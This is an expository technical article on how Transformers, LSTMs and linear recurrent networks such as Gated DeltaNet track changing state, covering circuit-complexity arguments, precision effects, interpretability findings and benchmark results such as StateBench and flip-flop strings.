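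Evaluating a longer formula requires applying the same trick to its own results. With three cups, this fails at the next level because LRLR is a rotation and rotations of three cups commute, so the next sequence always cancels. With four objects, it fails one level later. With five, suitably chosen moves produce a result of the same kind as themselves, so the nesting can continue without limit. Each level makes the sequence four times as long, so a formula of depth about log n becomes a sequence whose length is polynomial in n.

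The third step was still an assumption in November 2026, when *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* relied on it. AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory that autumn, but this doesn't appear to be one of them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none with a title indicating a separation of the two classes. Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP separates two classes of algebraic circuits, but Lance Fortnow explains in the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

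### Adding layers as the text grows

The argument assumes a fixed number of layers. If the number can grow with the length of the text, it needs to grow only slowly, because the way operations are grouped in a word problem doesn't change the result. In an associative scan, each position combines its own operation with one from further back, and the distance doubles each round. The table shows this for the four moves L, R, R, L.

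| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | L | R | R | L |
| After round 1 | L | LR: first cup to the end | RR: nothing | RL: last cup to the front |
| After round 2 | L | LR: first cup to the end | LRR: same as L | LRRL: nothing |

In round 1, every position after the first combines with the one before it. In round 2, position 4 combines with position 2, which already covers the first two moves. After two rounds, each position holds the combined operation for all the moves up to that point. Seven rounds cover 128 moves, and 16 rounds cover 65,536.

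*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a Transformer can track any system with finitely many states if its number of layers grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. They point out that the proof constructs a solution but doesn't establish whether a model can learn one.

A model with a fixed number of layers will still run out of them if the sequence is long enough. But going from a thousand moves to a million adds only ten rounds, so a model with dozens of layers may be able to handle sequences far longer than the texts it is given. The circuit argument therefore doesn't explain why a large Transformer would fail after a few hundred moves.

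### How precision moves the boundary

The first step of the argument also depends on an assumption about numerical precision. If weights are stored with a fixed number of bits, small attention weights round to zero. For example, uniform attention gives each of n tokens a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero once the text is long enough. A network with fixed precision therefore can't count reliably over a long text.

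*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* combines earlier results with new proofs for several kinds of arithmetic. Under its main model of fixed precision, a Transformer with ordinary softmax attention can solve exactly the write-once problems. One head can do the basic task by attending to any token that turns the switch on. If the network instead adds floating-point numbers from left to right, as computers normally do, it can also solve some overwriting problems.

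Computing the attention average with extra precision lets softmax Transformers solve some problems beyond the write-once level, but not all problems that involve overwriting. Softmax always gives earlier assignments some weight, so in a long text the old values together can outweigh the latest one.

When each number has about log n bits, theorists can prove more for averaging hard attention, a simplified form in which a head attends equally to all positions tied for the highest score and ignores the rest. If scores rise slightly with position, the head finds the latest assignment. For a counter, a block of eight layers first uses uniform attention to measure how often each increment has occurred, then turns these counts into a remainder. Stacking such blocks covers the whole third level. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, neither these networks nor softmax attention with the same precision can go beyond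 that level, and it isn't known whether softmax attention reaches it.

Changing the precision can therefore move a Transformer between the first and third levels, but it doesn't bring a fixed-depth Transformer to the fourth if the number of bits grows no faster than log n.

### Writing the state down

A language model can also get around the depth limit by writing out its reasoning. For the moves L, R, R, L, it would write BAC, BCA, BAC and ABC. To produce each arrangement, it needs only the last one it wrote and the next move, which takes a single update. The model then reads its output back in at the bottom layer, so the written text serves as a recurrent state, and the number of successive steps grows with the number of tokens written. The circuit argument applies only to a single pass through the layers, not to the whole process.

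The one-layer Transformer that Huang and colleagues studied needed this method for parity. The method requires at least one extra generated token for each update, and the model also has to use what it wrote. Mozer and colleagues show Gemini 3 Thinking failing to do so in a guessing game. The model chose 42 as the secret number in its written reasoning, then correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. When the user guessed 42, it answered "lower" again. This is one conversation, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

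### Finding a solution in training

The proofs above concern what a network can compute with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights. The four levels give some indication of where training will have trouble. For problems in the upper two levels, sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the text, as it does for parity, while for those in the lower two it grows more slowly. Hahn and Rofin's result on fragile solutions therefore applies most strongly to counting and swapping.

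In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers to continue number sequences in which each number was a fixed combination of the previous two, modulo 127. The rule for combining them varied between sequences, and the model had to infer it from the numbers. When trained on all the rules together, a two-layer model learned two rules but not three. Larger models learned three, but no size tested learned four. When the researchers introduced the rules one at a time, the two-layer model learned all four.

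The two-layer network's expressive power therefore didn't cause the limit in joint training. The task is easier than the cups task in one respect, because the earlier numbers are in the text and the model doesn't have to track a hidden state.

### What an LSTM can simulate

An LSTM can follow any system with a finite number of states, which covers all four levels. The construction extends the earlier example with two memory bits. Give the network one cell for each pair of an arrangement and a move, or 12 cells for the cups. The cell for BAC and R should be 1 when the arrangement was BAC and the current move is R, and 0 otherwise. Its forget gate stays closed, its candidate content stays at about 1, and its input gate is

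i = σ(20[R] + 20h_BAC − 28)

Here h_BAC is the sum of the previous outputs of the two cells that lead to BAC, "ABC and L" and "BCA and R". As before, an active cell outputs about 0.76, so the gate opens only if both conditions hold. A start marker can switch on one more cell that represents the initial ABC.

Every step sets each cell to nearly 0 or nearly 1, so small errors don't build up over a long sequence. For five objects and two kinds of move, the same design uses 240 cells plus the start cell, whatever the sequence's length. Much smaller solutions probably exist.

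This construction works because each gate's value depends on the old state and the new token together. The hidden-to-hidden connections, which linear recurrent networks omit, make this possible. As with the Transformer proofs, the construction doesn't show that training will find such a solution, although the LSTM that Delétang and colleagues trained on parity did generalize perfectly to longer strings.

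### What linear recurrent networks need

Linear recurrent networks process a text of n tokens in about log n rounds, so the argument about fixed depth doesn't rule out that they can track a state. Whether they can do so depends on the transition matrix A_t, which multiplies the old state at each token.

In many of these networks the matrix is diagonal, so it multiplies each entry of the state by its own number and can't move content between entries. Multiplying many diagonal matrices together only requires multiplying the numbers in each position separately, which circuits in TC⁰ can do. Networks with diagonal matrices therefore face the same barrier at the fourth level as Transformers. If the numbers are also never negative, the networks stay within the second level, according to a 2024 result by Yash Sarrof and colleagues cited in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*.

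Gated DeltaNet can move content between entries. Leaving out its overall shrinking factor, its transition matrix is

A_t = I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k_t is a key of length 1 and β_t is the strength of the update. The matrix multiplies the part of the state along k_t by 1 − β_t and leaves the rest alone. In mathematical terms, its eigenvalues are 1 and 1 − β_t. Suppose two entries hold the values A and B, the key is (1, −1)/√2, and the network writes no new content.

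| β | Eigenvalue along the key | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (A, B) |
| 1 | 0 | ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) |
| 2 | −1 | (B, A) |

At β = 1, both entries hold the average, so the information about which value was where is lost. A swap requires β = 2, which reverses the sign of the difference between A and B. The original Gated DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so its eigenvalues are never negative. An extended version allows β up to 2. Merrill and colleagues proved that the extended version can solve the word problem for any finite system at fixed precision, so adding attention layers would not let it solve more of these problems.

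One such matrix can swap two cups but can't rotate three, because a rotation takes two swaps. To rotate three, a network can spread the work over several layers or, as in a related design called DeltaProduct, multiply several of these matrices together for each token.

A single layer can still overwrite stored values when β is at most 1. Setting β to 1 replaces whatever the state held under a key with the new value, and setting it to 0 skips the token. Stacks of these layers can solve every second-level problem.

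### How rounding can track parity

Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that linear recurrent networks without negative eigenvalues can't tell whether a run of identical tokens has an even length. In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* pointed out that their proof assumes exact arithmetic. With rounding, Gated DeltaNet can solve this problem even if β never exceeds 1.

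The example uses β = 1 and the key (−3, 4)/5, which give this matrix:

| A_t | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 16/25 | 12/25 |
| Row 2 | 12/25 | 9/25 |

The network stores numbers as multiples of 1/25 and rounds after every multiplication. Let the state, in these units, be (9, 8). The first entry of the next state is 5.76 + 3.84, which rounds to 6 + 4 = 10. The second is 4.32 + 2.88, which rounds to 4 + 3 = 7. Applying the same matrix to (10, 7) gives (9, 8) again. As long as the token repeats, the difference between the entries alternates between 1 and 3, so a later layer can use it to tell whether the count is even.

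With exact arithmetic, the state would move to (9.6, 7.2) after one step and stay there. The alternation comes entirely from rounding, so it shows what a network with rounded numbers can represent. There is no evidence yet that trained networks count this way, although some without negative eigenvalues learned self-referential updates.

Linear recurrent networks in general don't always need negative eigenvalues, even with exact arithmetic. The paper gives two matrices whose only eigenvalue is 1. Applying them in turn rotates the state, which returns to its starting value after six rounds. Gated DeltaNet can't use these matrices, and how much of the third level it can reach without negative eigenvalues is still an open question.

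The table shows which problems each design can solve at every length, given suitable weights. The results for log n bits assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

| Network | Precision | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, softmax attention | Fixed | Write once, and some overwriting in certain arithmetic |
| Transformer, softmax attention | Higher inside attention only | Write once and some overwriting |
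| Transformer, softmax attention | About log n bits | None beyond self-referential updates; exact reach unknown |
| Transformer, averaging hard attention | About log n bits | Everything up to self-referential updates |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Fixed | All overwriting, some self-referential updates |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | Fixed | All four levels |
| LSTM | Fixed | All four levels |

### Two methods in trained Transformers

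Li and colleagues studied how trained Transformers compose permutations. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, for three objects and for five, and used 90% of them for training. The models had to output the result after every permutation. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model.

They considered four possible methods and worked out what an observer should see if a model used each one. In the table, the scan with parity first determines whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible answers. A scan then supplies the remaining information.

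| Method | Layers for n permutations | Sign in patching | Sign in probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | About n | The prefix to restore grows by one position per layer | Readable results grow by one position per layer |
| All at once | Constant | After a certain layer, only the whole sequence will do | All results become readable at a certain layer |
| Associative scan | About log n | The prefix to restore doubles with each layer | Readable results double with each layer |
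| Scan with parity | About log n | Depends on whether the two answers have the same parity | As for the scan, but parity is readable early |

The patching experiment used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first permutation. Li and colleagues ran the model on the altered sequence, replaced all token states up to a chosen position in one layer with those from the original run, and measured how far the answer moved back toward the original.

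The scan of L, R, R, L shows why the prefix that must be restored doubles with each round. Before round 1, information about the first move is only at position 1, so restoring that state restores the answer. After round 1, the last position is about to read position 2, so the experimenter has to restore positions 1 and 2. After round 2, the answer is at position 4, so only restoring all four positions works.

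If the model computes parity separately, this pattern appears only when the original and altered sequences have answers with the same parity. When the parities differ, the last position already holds the wrong parity after the early layers, and restoring part of the sequence can't correct it.

With both three and five objects, some models showed signs of the associative scan and others showed signs of the scan with parity. Patching and probing indicated the same method for each model. In the models with the parity method, restoring a prefix in the middle layers produced answers of the wrong parity, as predicted. These models also had early-layer attention heads that attended mainly to odd permutations (those equal to an odd number of swaps). In one three-object model, the clearest of these heads favoured odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In a comparable model without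 the parity method, no head did so at more than about 3% of lengths.

Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. With 12 layers, a model could cover only about 12 of the 100 permutations that way, so one that solved the whole task had to use another method. They also found no evidence of the all-at-once method, although it is possible in theory for three objects.

The signs must be present if a model uses a given method, but they don't prove that it does. They show when the model combines information from different parts of the sequence, but not exactly how. The models were also trained specifically on permutations, and it is not yet known whether language models track situations in ordinary text the same way.

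### Which method a model learns

Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different methods, one the plain scan and the other the parity method. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity method. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two, and model size had little effect on which method a model learned.

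Li and colleagues could also influence which method a model learned. First training a model to predict parity led it to learn the parity method, even when the model was pretrained Pythia. Training new models on artificial documents of permutation tokens, in which some tokens tended to occur together, led them to learn the plain scan. Documents of random tokens had no such effect.

Models that learned the plain scan usually generalized to longer sequences than those that learned the parity method, though both were perfect up to about their training length and then got worse abruptly. Models with the parity method kept getting the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the full answer right. In five runs that began with short sequences, every model learned to handle sequences of 25 permutations. By then, the two that learned the plain scan could also handle 50, while the three that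 learned the parity method needed more training to do so.

The drop beyond the training length may occur because a scan of 100 permutations needs only seven rounds, so the model never had to learn an eighth during training. A Transformer can therefore learn to solve a fourth-level problem, but only up to a limited length, which is compatible with the circuit argument.

### A state that moves up through the layers

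Mozer and colleagues argued in April 2026 that the layers of a feedforward network are the wrong place to keep a state. If each new state depends on the old one, as in a recurrent network, it has to be in a higher layer than the old one, because each layer reads only the layers below it. Each update therefore moves the state up until the model runs out of layers.

An associative scan avoids much of this by combining updates before applying them. Mozer and colleagues accept that this works for updates of a suitable form, but they object that the result still appears in an upper layer, where the lower layers can't use it when they process later tokens. This matters if the state should affect how the model interprets the next words, but not if the model only has to report where the cups are.

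Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man who takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". In earlier experiments by Michael Lepori and colleagues on the model Gemma2-9B, the lower layers did not resolve the meaning of "bank", and only higher layers represented it as a river bank. If the meaning is resolved in the sixth layer, the first five layers process every later word without that information. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice about footwear for a river bank and, when asked immediately afterwards whether there was a cash machine at this bank, answered that it was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues report that newer models make this mistake much less often, but they still regard it as a sign of a basic limitation. Better training can evidently reduce the errors without changing the architecture.

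Running the same layers several times doesn't solve the problem, because the state still moves upward with each update. Mozer and colleagues also consider written-out reasoning a poor solution for inferences that people make automatically, such as choosing the meaning of a word. They favour connections that carry the state from upper layers back to lower ones, or along the text within a layer.

For an arbitrary update, recurrent connections force the model to process tokens one at a time during training, as an LSTM does. The extended Gated DeltaNet avoids this for finite systems because its updates are linear. For other updates, one compromise is to process the tokens within each block in parallel and pass a state from each block to the next.

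## Benchmark results on remembering and updating state

Researchers measure how well networks learn to remember and update a state in practice by training them on short sequences and testing them on longer or less typical ones. Four benchmarks of this kind cover most of the order dependence defined earlier.

| Benchmark | Year | Architectures | Training | Testing | Kind of order dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
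| Chomsky-hierarchy tasks | 2022 | LSTM, Transformer | 1–40 tokens | 41–500 tokens | Varies by task |
| Flip-flop strings | 2023 | LSTM, Transformer | 512 tokens | 512 tokens, in unusual mixes | Latest value |
| Code traces | 2026 | DeltaNet, Transformer | 8–64 commands | Longer traces, such as 128 commands | Composition of updates |
| StateBench | 2026 | Gated DeltaNet, Transformer, hybrids | 8–256 updates | Up to 64,000 updates | None, latest value or composition, by level |

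DeltaNet is Gated DeltaNet without the factor that shrinks the whole state. Neither 2026 benchmark includes an LSTM. Recent work on state tracking mostly tests linear recurrent networks, so LSTM results are mostly older and come from smaller networks.

### Formal-language tasks from 2022

Delétang and colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks grouped by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the kind of memory they require. The LSTM had one layer of 256 units. The Transformer had five layers, 64-dimensional token states and no causal mask, so it could get token order only from positional encodings. The researchers tried four encodings, as well as no encoding, and kept whichever did best.

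The score is the percentage of output tokens that the network got right on strings longer than those in training. The table gives the best of ten runs, with the average in brackets.

| Task | Example | Kind of order dependence | Guessing | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Even number of b's in aaabba? Yes | None | 50 | 100 (100) | 52.0 (50.4) |
| Even pairs | Same first and last letter in aabba? Yes | Absolute position | 50 | 100 (100) | 96.4 (67.7) |
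| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 1 + 2 − 4: 4 | Composition of updates | 20 | 100 (100) | 24.2 (23.1) |
| String reversal | aabba: abbaa | Verbatim reproduction | 50 | 60.9 (59.5) | 62.3 (56.1) |
| Bucket sort | 421302214: 011222344 | None | 20 | 99.3 (79.4) | 91.9 (35.7) |

Whether a task depends on order doesn't predict these scores, as the earlier discussion of parity and even pairs suggested. The LSTM did well on tasks that needed only a fixed set of states or a few counters. Bucket sort, for example, needs one counter per symbol, and an LSTM cell can count by adding the same amount each time its symbol appears. The LSTM scored little better than guessing on reversal, which requires remembering every token in order.

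The Transformer did no better at reversal, although it keeps a vector for every token. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the positional encodings are the cause, because they take on new values in longer strings. The first layer's activations looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 tokens but completely different for strings of 150. This evidence is correlational, because they did not test whether restoring familiar activations would restore accuracy.

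The Transformer had a different problem with cycle navigation. An agent moves forward, moves back or stays put on a ring of five places, and the network must output the agent's final place. This depends only on the number of each kind of move, not their order. The best Transformer scored 61.9% and the best LSTM 100%. In the Transformer's first layer, attention heads spread their weight evenly over the string, which gives the share of each kind of move instead of the count. As with parity, one extra token changes the share less in a longer string. The activations for the five possible answers formed clear clusters at length 20 but overlapped in longer strings.

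### The same tasks in 2026

Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, reran several of these tasks with the same training and test lengths and added Gated DeltaNet. Their networks were small, with about 160,000 parameters. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

| Task | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer, ALiBi | Transformer, randomized rotary |
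|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 53.4 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Even pairs | 100 | 52.2 | 61.1 | 91.5 |
| Cycle navigation | 60.3 | 25.8 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
| Recall of the first four symbols | 100 | 18.9 | 90.0 | 58.5 |
| Balanced brackets, up to 12 deep | 82.1 | 74.6 | 84.4 | 98.7 |

In the recall task, the first four symbols determine the answer, and the rest are distractors. The randomized encoding assigns tokens positions from a wider range during training, so that longer strings don't use positions the model wasn't trained on.

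Across all 21 tasks, the LSTM scored 100% on 15, Gated DeltaNet on two and the Transformer with ALiBi on four. But the Transformer with randomized positions beat the LSTM by more than 16 points on deeply nested brackets. The LSTM also scored only 60.3% on cycle navigation, where Delétang and colleagues' LSTMs averaged 90%, so the training set-up matters for LSTMs too. A new design by Pert and colleagues, which merges neighbouring tokens in pairs much as an associative scan does, scored 100% on 18 tasks.

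Gated DeltaNet's result on parity is not surprising if the update strength β stayed at or below 1, as in the original design that Pert and colleagues cite. The result on even pairs is harder to explain, because the network only has to store the first token and compare it with the last. Gated DeltaNet can represent this solution with β at most 1, but these small networks did not learn it.

### Flip-flop strings

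Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, reduced the latest-value question to a single bit. A flip-flop string consists of instructions, each with a bit after it. The instruction w writes its bit to memory, i means that the reader should ignore the bit, and r asks for the bit in memory. Take the string "w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 i 1 r":

| Instruction | w 1 | i 0 | w 0 | i 1 | i 1 | r |
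|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit in memory | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct next token is 0. A model that repeated the most recent bit or chose the most common one would answer 1. Swapping the two writes changes the correct answer to 1.

Every string in the main experiments had 512 tokens, so the models were not tested on longer strings than they were trained on. In the training strings, 80% of the randomly chosen instructions were i (ignore), and the rest were split equally between w (write) and r (read). Liu and colleagues tested the models on two unusual mixes. Sparse strings had 98% ignore instructions, so only about one instruction in 100 was a write, compared with one in ten during training. Dense strings had only 10% ignore instructions, so they had many writes close together.

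The main Transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters. It made no errors on new strings drawn from the training mix. On sparse and dense strings, most runs made occasional errors, with no clear pattern. The error rate varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed, and even between points in the same run.

The LSTM had one layer and 133,000 parameters, and was trained for a twentieth as many steps as the Transformer, but it made no errors on the unusual strings in any of 100 runs. LSTMs with up to 8,192 units or four layers also made no errors in smaller experiments. The LSTM's gates are best suited to this task because a cell has to replace its value after a w and keep it otherwise. The bit arrives one token after the instruction, so the gates also need the previous instruction, which they can get from the hidden vector.

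### Why the Transformer makes rare errors

A two-layer Transformer can represent the task, and a single attention head can find the latest write. Liu and colleagues describe two reasons why a trained model might still miss that write.

**Attention dilution**, the softmax problem in which many irrelevant tokens together outweigh the relevant one, affects sparse strings most. Suppose the latest write scores 5 points higher than every other token. Among n tokens, its weight is

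e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

which is 94% for 10 tokens, 60% for 100 and 23% for 512. A larger gap in scores delays the problem, but for any fixed gap the weight shrinks towards zero as the string grows.

A head can **select the wrong write** even when its attention is sharp. In a dense string, it has to score the latest write above many others that differ from it only in position. Liu and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer model with a linear positional encoding. They found that even a head that reads only the highest-scoring token can select the wrong write unless its weights meet an exact condition.

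The researchers tried to remove the errors with different encodings, more data, larger models and several kinds of regularization, training 10,625 Transformers in all. A penalty for diffuse attention cut errors by about a factor of ten but didn't eliminate them, and some models with sharp attention focused on an old write. Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense strings worked far better, and six of the 25 models trained this way made no errors. Transformers can therefore learn reliable memory, though it is hard to learn from typical examples.

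The LSTM's perfect score shows only that the network can remember one bit across a few hundred distracting tokens. A harder task might require many bits or a much longer memory.

### StateBench: one problem at four levels

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduced StateBench and its four levels of update. Each StateBench problem gives starting values to between 2 and 16 variables, then changes them 8 to 64,000 times. The model must pick the correct final values from five options, so random guessing would average 20% accuracy.

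The easier versions of each problem come from the hardest one. Suppose `a` started at 7 and now holds 3, `b` holds 8, and the next line copies `b` into `a`.

| Level | Line in the problem | Value of a afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Swap by reference | a ← b | 8 |
| Self-referential update | a ← a + 5 | 8 |
| Overwrite by value | a ← 8 | 8 |
| Write once | a ← 7 | 7 |

The hardest version performs each swap as three copies using a temporary variable, and includes some lines that assign new constants. All four versions have the same number of variables and updates, with the updates in the same places, so differences in accuracy come from the kind of update. The order of the lines doesn't matter in the write-once version, because every line repeats the variable's starting value.

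The benchmark's developers trained models with 275 million parameters directly on these problems, using 8 to 256 updates. The hybrids combine Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers that have no positional encoding. The paper plots the results as curves, so the table describes them in words.

| Model | Write once and overwrite | Self-referential update | Swap by reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no encoding | Good at training lengths, worse immediately beyond them | Doesn't generalize to longer sequences | Doesn't fully learn the training lengths |
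| Transformer, rotary | Good up to about 10 times the training length | Doesn't generalize to longer sequences | Doesn't fully learn the training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Perfect on longer sequences | Perfect on longer sequences | Perfect at training lengths, worse immediately beyond them |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | Perfect on longer sequences | Perfect on longer sequences | Good up to about 10 times the training length |
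| Hybrids | Near-perfect on longer sequences | Near-perfect on longer sequences | Like Gated DeltaNet; β up to 2 goes further |

Ten times the training length is about 2,500 updates. Adding attention to Gated DeltaNet made little difference, which fits the proof that the version with β up to 2 can already represent every finite system.

Theory predicts the ranking of the architectures better than their exact limits. In theory, even a low-precision Transformer can solve the write-once problem at any length, but the trained Transformers eventually failed at it. Similarly, Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 can represent swaps at any length, but its accuracy fell beyond about 2,500 updates. The models with β up to 1, however, handled self-referential updates, which many researchers had thought required negative eigenvalues.

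These results also differ from those of Pert and colleagues, whose Gated DeltaNet could not generalize even when the task was to remember the first token. Their models were more than a thousand times smaller and were never given strings of more than 40 tokens. The two studies don't show which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

### Sensitivity in StateBench and in real code

Measurements on the StateBench problems confirm that the two harder levels are more sensitive. The researchers measured each problem's sensitivity as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final result. The median was 0.08 for write-once and overwriting problems, 0.76 for self-referential updates and 0.75 for swaps. Among swap problems, the more sensitive ones were harder, even for models that had learned to solve problems of the lengths used in training.

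Training on less sensitive problems before more sensitive ones had almost no effect on Gated DeltaNet, hybrids or Transformers without positional encodings. It gave rotary Transformers only a small benefit at training lengths.

The researchers applied the same measure to CruxEval, a set of short Python functions with known outputs. Some functions had very low sensitivity and others very high, with fewer in between. This suggests that ordinary code contains updates of the harder kinds, although it doesn't show how often those updates cause language models to fail.

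### Pretrained models and the wording of the problem

Training a model directly on thousands of similar problems shows what its architecture can learn, but language models learn from general text. The researchers therefore also tested language models on StateBench without special training. The two largest, with 7 billion parameters each, were Olmo 3, a Transformer, and Olmo Hybrid, which has Gated DeltaNet layers with β up to 2. Most of their training texts had at most 8,000 tokens, and a final stage raised the limit to 64,000. The test problems had up to 128,000 tokens.

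Both 7B models did well on write-once problems. They reached only about 90% accuracy on overwriting, losing some accuracy within 8,000 tokens and noticeably more after that. Every pretrained model performed at chance on swaps at every length, and none of the models reliably solved self-referential updates.

A hybrid with about a twenty-fifth of Olmo Hybrid's parameters learned swaps when trained on them directly, so Olmo Hybrid's type of architecture alone can't explain its failure at swaps. Olmo Hybrid apparently didn't learn from general text to use its architecture's ability to handle swaps, at least not on problems of this kind.

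The wording also made a large difference. The same updates appeared in six formats:

- assignments in code;
- instructions for filling in spreadsheet cells;
- the painting of cubes;
- people who move between rooms;
- coloured status lights;
- "magic numbers" hidden in unrelated text.

Small pretrained models were almost perfect on write-once problems with magic numbers but close to chance on the same problems with spreadsheet cells. The 7B models also stayed accurate for longer with magic numbers. The magic-number format comes from RULER, a test of long-context models. The overall scores above use each model's best format, so they are closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect from an arbitrary prompt.

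### Frontier models

The researchers also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The models had to write out the final state instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on write-once and overwriting problems. On self-referential updates and swaps, their accuracy fell as the problems got longer, reaching chance level between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

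The paper calls them reasoning models but doesn't report whether they could reason in writing or use tools during the test. A model that could run Python would only have to execute the updates. A model that wrote down each new state would have to make thousands of small updates without a mistake, which is a different task from tracking the state in a single pass through its layers. The drop therefore shows that these models, as tested, were unreliable on long problems of this kind, but not whether the cause was a limit of the architecture or a failure to write out or check the steps.

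The handoff logs of Guo and colleagues, described earlier, gave a similar result for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

### Permutations as code traces

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the five-object word problem into Python sessions. Each command rearranges the values of five variables, and occasional print statements reveal part of the current state. The model learns by predicting the next token, as language models do, so it gets feedback on the state only where something is printed. Printing all five variables at once would make the task too easy, because the model could work out later states without using anything before that point.

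Siems and colleagues trained three models of about 280 million parameters: a Transformer, DeltaNet with β up to 1, and DeltaNet with β up to 2. The training traces grew from 8 commands, with a printout after each, to 64 commands, with a printout after every eighth. On traces of 128 commands with a printout after every sixteenth, only DeltaNet with β up to 2 tracked the state reliably across five runs, and the Transformer did not learn to track it at all.

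Pretraining didn't solve the problem for Transformers. Siems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on traces of 64 commands. When each command was a single swap, the model's accuracy fell as printouts became rarer, and it failed to learn the task when commands could rearrange all five variables at once.

They also found where DeltaNet tracks the state. In layer 12, one attention-like head set β close to 2, the value needed for a swap, for most tokens. The researchers then capped β at 1 in one head of that layer at a time. Capping this head sharply reduced accuracy, while capping any other had no effect. This is causal evidence that the trained network uses the mechanism described in theory, though it comes from one network and the commands were always fully visible.

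### Uncertain updates

Real programs often contain updates whose result the reader can't see. For example, a program may swap two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. The best a model can do is keep a probability for each possible state and revise these probabilities when printed output rules out some states. Siems and colleagues argue that linear recurrent networks are worse at this than nonlinear ones such as LSTMs.

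Suppose a system has three states and is equally likely to be in state 2 or state 3. A hidden random event moves it to state 1 half the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. A printout then shows that it is not in state 1. The table lists the values for states 1, 2 and 3.

| Step | Correct probabilities | Values in a linear state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| After the random event | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
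| After the printout | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/4, 1/4 |
| After another event and printout | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/8, 1/8 |

Once a printout has ruled out state 1, the correct update divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. That sum depends on the current state, so a linear update can't divide by it. A linear update can set the first entry to zero but can't rescale the others. A nonlinear layer above can still recover the correct ratio until the values become too small to store, which happens after about two dozen rounds in 16-bit half-precision arithmetic. A nonlinear recurrent network can rescale its state at every step.

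Siems and colleagues also considered a more compact state that stores, for each position, the probability of each element being there. A printout can then reset an entry directly to 1. This works if the program prints every variable regularly, but if it keeps printing the same variable, the probabilities for the others fade.

Their argument covers only these two ways of storing probabilities, and a network might learn another. They report no experiment comparing trained linear and nonlinear networks on uncertain updates, so the advantage for LSTMs here remains a prediction.

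### Recent tests of LSTMs and their relatives

Some studies from 2025 and 2026 do test nonlinear recurrent networks on updates that are fully visible. *M²RNN* (2026) uses the word problem for three objects, training on sequences of 128 moves and testing on sequences of up to 512. Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 did not learn the task. Gated DeltaProduct, which multiplies two update matrices per token, was almost perfect up to 256 moves and then failed. A GRU and the paper's own nonlinear network generalized better. One Gated DeltaNet matrix can swap two objects but can't rotate three. A swap in StateBench takes three lines of text, so the network has several updates to carry it out, which may be why Gated DeltaNet did better there.

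*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares an LSTM with a Transformer that writes out intermediate states, both trained on word problems of up to 20 updates. The LSTM kept 100% accuracy at every longer length tested, while the Transformer's accuracy fell from 99% to 0% as the problems got longer. Writing out the state doesn't ensure that a Transformer will keep updating it correctly on longer inputs.

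The LSTM's direct successor, xLSTM, has two kinds of layer. The sLSTM layer keeps the hidden-to-hidden connections, and the mLSTM layer drops them so that training can run in parallel. In *Structured Linear CDEs* (2025), the original LSTM scored at least 99.9% on each of four regular-language tasks. The sLSTM network scored 100% on two of them but only 39.2% and 34.8% on the others. A Transformer averaged 47.7%. Results for xLSTM therefore can't be treated as results for the original LSTM, even when the xLSTM network keeps the nonlinear recurrence.

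In *On Subquadratic Architectures*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) compared xLSTM with Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, another linear recurrent network. They report that xLSTM could both count and track states on sequences much longer than those it was trained on. They also trained hybrids with 400 million parameters on code and measured how often at least one of 64 attempts solved a HumanEval programming problem. The xLSTM hybrid led the next-best model by 1.43 percentage points after 20 billion training tokens and by 0.90 after 100 billion.

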